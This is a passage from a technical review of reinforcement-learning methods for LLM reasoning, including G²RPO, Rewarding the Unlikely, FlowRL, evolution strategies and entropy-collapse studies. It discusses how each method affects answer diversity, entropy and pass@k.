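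For comparison, the chance that two answers use the same method is 0.505 when answers split 55/45 between two methods and 0.81 when they split 89/11. GRPO thus left the larger model's correct answers about as concentrated as if a 55/45 split had become 89/11. G²RPO made them far more varied than before training.

However, the clusters may not correspond to different methods. Few competition problems can be solved in ten different ways, yet the larger model's answers formed more than ten clusters from at most 16 rollouts. Its token entropy also rose from 0.87 to 1.90 nats. Since the bonus rewards a rollout for being in a small cluster, the model can earn it by changing its wording or layout. Measuring success with the same kind of clustering wouldn't reveal this. A separate judge that groups answers by strategy, like the one Yu and colleagues used, would be a better test.

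*Back to Basics* (2026) provides a little evidence that such gains go beyond wording. Its training method also produced more varied correct answers on AIME 2024 than GRPO did, although the answers contained slightly fewer distinct word pairs. The paper attributes the extra variety to the structure and meaning of the reasoning.

### Rewarding improbable correct answers

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) uses the model's own probabilities instead of clusters. It ranks the answers in a group by probability and gives extra reward to the less likely correct ones. This is meant to correct what *CoRPO* (2025) describes as GRPO's rank bias, in which training reinforces likely answers and neglects rare ones.

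He and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a small neural network that chooses among actions. After 200 steps of GRPO, pass@k had improved at the training difficulty for every k up to 32. On harder versions, pass@32 declined, and on the hardest it fell almost to chance. With the extra reward, training reinforced likely and unlikely actions more equally, and both pass@32 and entropy rose substantially.

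In this toy task, one action is a complete answer, so the rank directly shows which option is rare. A language model's answer also contains hundreds of other choices. Suppose the log probabilities of complete answers vary with a standard deviation of 15 nats, and that A's and B's answers otherwise have the same distribution. At 55/45, choosing B lowers an answer's log probability by only 0.2 nats. A random B answer then ranks below a random A answer 50.4% of the time, so the extra reward hardly distinguishes A from B. At 99/1, the B answer ranks lower 59% of the time.

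The reward could therefore help somewhat after a preference has hardened, but it would do little to keep the preference from hardening. Length also affects the ranking, because longer answers tend to have lower total probability. If B's solutions are usually longer, a reward based on total probability would favor B even when the two methods are equally common.

### FlowRL

*FlowRL* (2025) trains a model to match the probabilities of its answers to a distribution derived from their rewards, rather than to maximize reward, so that less common valid answers keep some probability. The paper reports average improvements of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO on mathematics benchmarks.

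The effect of reward matching on a 55/45 split depends on the target distribution. If the target includes the original model's probabilities as a factor, two equally rewarded methods can keep their original ratio. If the target depends on reward alone, every correct answer has the same probability, so the method that can be written in more ways gets the larger share. The resulting preference could be stronger than the original.

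A small reward gap also has a limited effect under a distribution of this kind. If an answer's target probability is proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is its reward and τ is a fixed constant, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by exp(0.01/τ), the same factor as in the entropy bonus formula. A small τ would therefore make A nearly certain here too.

### Evolution strategies

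Evolution strategies (ES) update a model's weights without assigning advantages to tokens. At each step, the algorithm makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, measures each copy's reward, and moves the original weights toward the changes that led to higher rewards.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared ES and GRPO using the same amount of computation, with 32 changed copies of the model for ES and eight rollouts per prompt for GRPO. They trained three models on GSM8K and a fourth on a harder dataset. On average, both algorithms raised pass@1, GRPO by more, but ES had higher pass@16 and pass@32. Across 18 comparisons with the GSM8K-trained models, GRPO fell below the untrained model on both pass@16 and pass@32 15 times.

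They also measured entropy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four answer options each, while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K. Entropy dropped substantially under GRPO and changed little under ES. But 16 random guesses at a GPQA question would include the right answer 99% of the time, so a lower pass@16 there may mean only that the model's guesses vary less.

ES never reinforces sampled answers directly, but it estimates the gradient of the average reward, as an ordinary policy gradient does. With small enough random changes, the two should follow the same path on average, so A's lead would still grow in the model with two correct methods and one way to fail. A reward gap would also push ES toward A.

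The difference in the experiments may come from larger random changes, from noise, or from ES's smaller improvement in pass@1. Comparing the algorithms at equal accuracy would help separate the last explanation from the others. Ba and colleagues also tried running one algorithm after the other to combine GRPO's gains in pass@1 with ES's gains at larger k. Training this way could also show whether a preference that hardened under GRPO weakens under ES.

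### When entropy rises too far

Too much entropy can ruin training. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which the reward suddenly fell by more than half. They used Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on three datasets, with four updates per batch and *DAPO* settings chosen because training collapsed under them. Entropy rose sharply as the reward fell in all four combinations they tested.

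They then filtered the token updates used in training, based on a formula for each update's effect on entropy. Removing the updates that would raise entropy most kept all four combinations stable throughout training. When they also removed the updates that would lower entropy most, entropy rose earlier and the reward collapsed sooner than in the original runs. For Gemma3-4B on the MATH-500 problems, the reward collapsed after about 250 steps instead of 500.

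The second filter removed more updates than the first, so the stability didn't come simply from training less. The experiments are evidence that rising entropy helped cause the failures in these runs, but they don't show how often ordinary RLVR fails this way. They also show that entropy-lowering updates, which harden preferences in other settings, can be necessary for stable training.

Luo and colleagues found a similar limit. Multiplying the weight of improbable tokens by as little as 1.05 made entropy grow steadily unless the extra weight was switched off, and a factor of 2 made training diverge. With a factor of 1.1, switching off the extra weight whenever entropy exceeded a target raised AIME 2024 accuracy at 1,000 steps from 36.7% to 38.0%. Accuracy also depended on the target. After 4,000 steps, it was 40.4% with a target of 0.1 nats, 44.2% with 0.3 and 42.8% with 0.4.

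When entropy rises out of control, the split between A and B may well move closer to 50/50, but the model also gets worse at carrying out either method. A test of whether a preference survives should therefore count only correct answers or report them separately.

### Evidence about traits

Luo and colleagues came closest to measuring an ordinary trait when they counted words linked to reflection in the answers Qwen2.5-32B gave during training. Their six categories included hesitation ("perhaps"), contrast ("however") and self-correction. The model used more of these words in every category when trained with STARE than with GRPO, with the largest differences in reflection and self-correction.

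The likely reason is that such words are often improbable when the model writes them, so STARE gives them extra weight when they appear in correct answers. An entropy-preserving method can therefore promote a trait of its own. The counts relied on simple text patterns. Luo and colleagues also compared STARE with GRPO rather than with the model before training, so the counts do not show whether STARE preserved an existing habit or strengthened it.

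Like entropy, the clusters in G²RPO measure how spread out the answers are but not which ones became more common. Yu and colleagues tracked solution methods more directly, but Clip-Cov did not keep entropy high in their smaller model, so their results give little evidence about what happens to a preference when Clip-Cov does keep entropy high.
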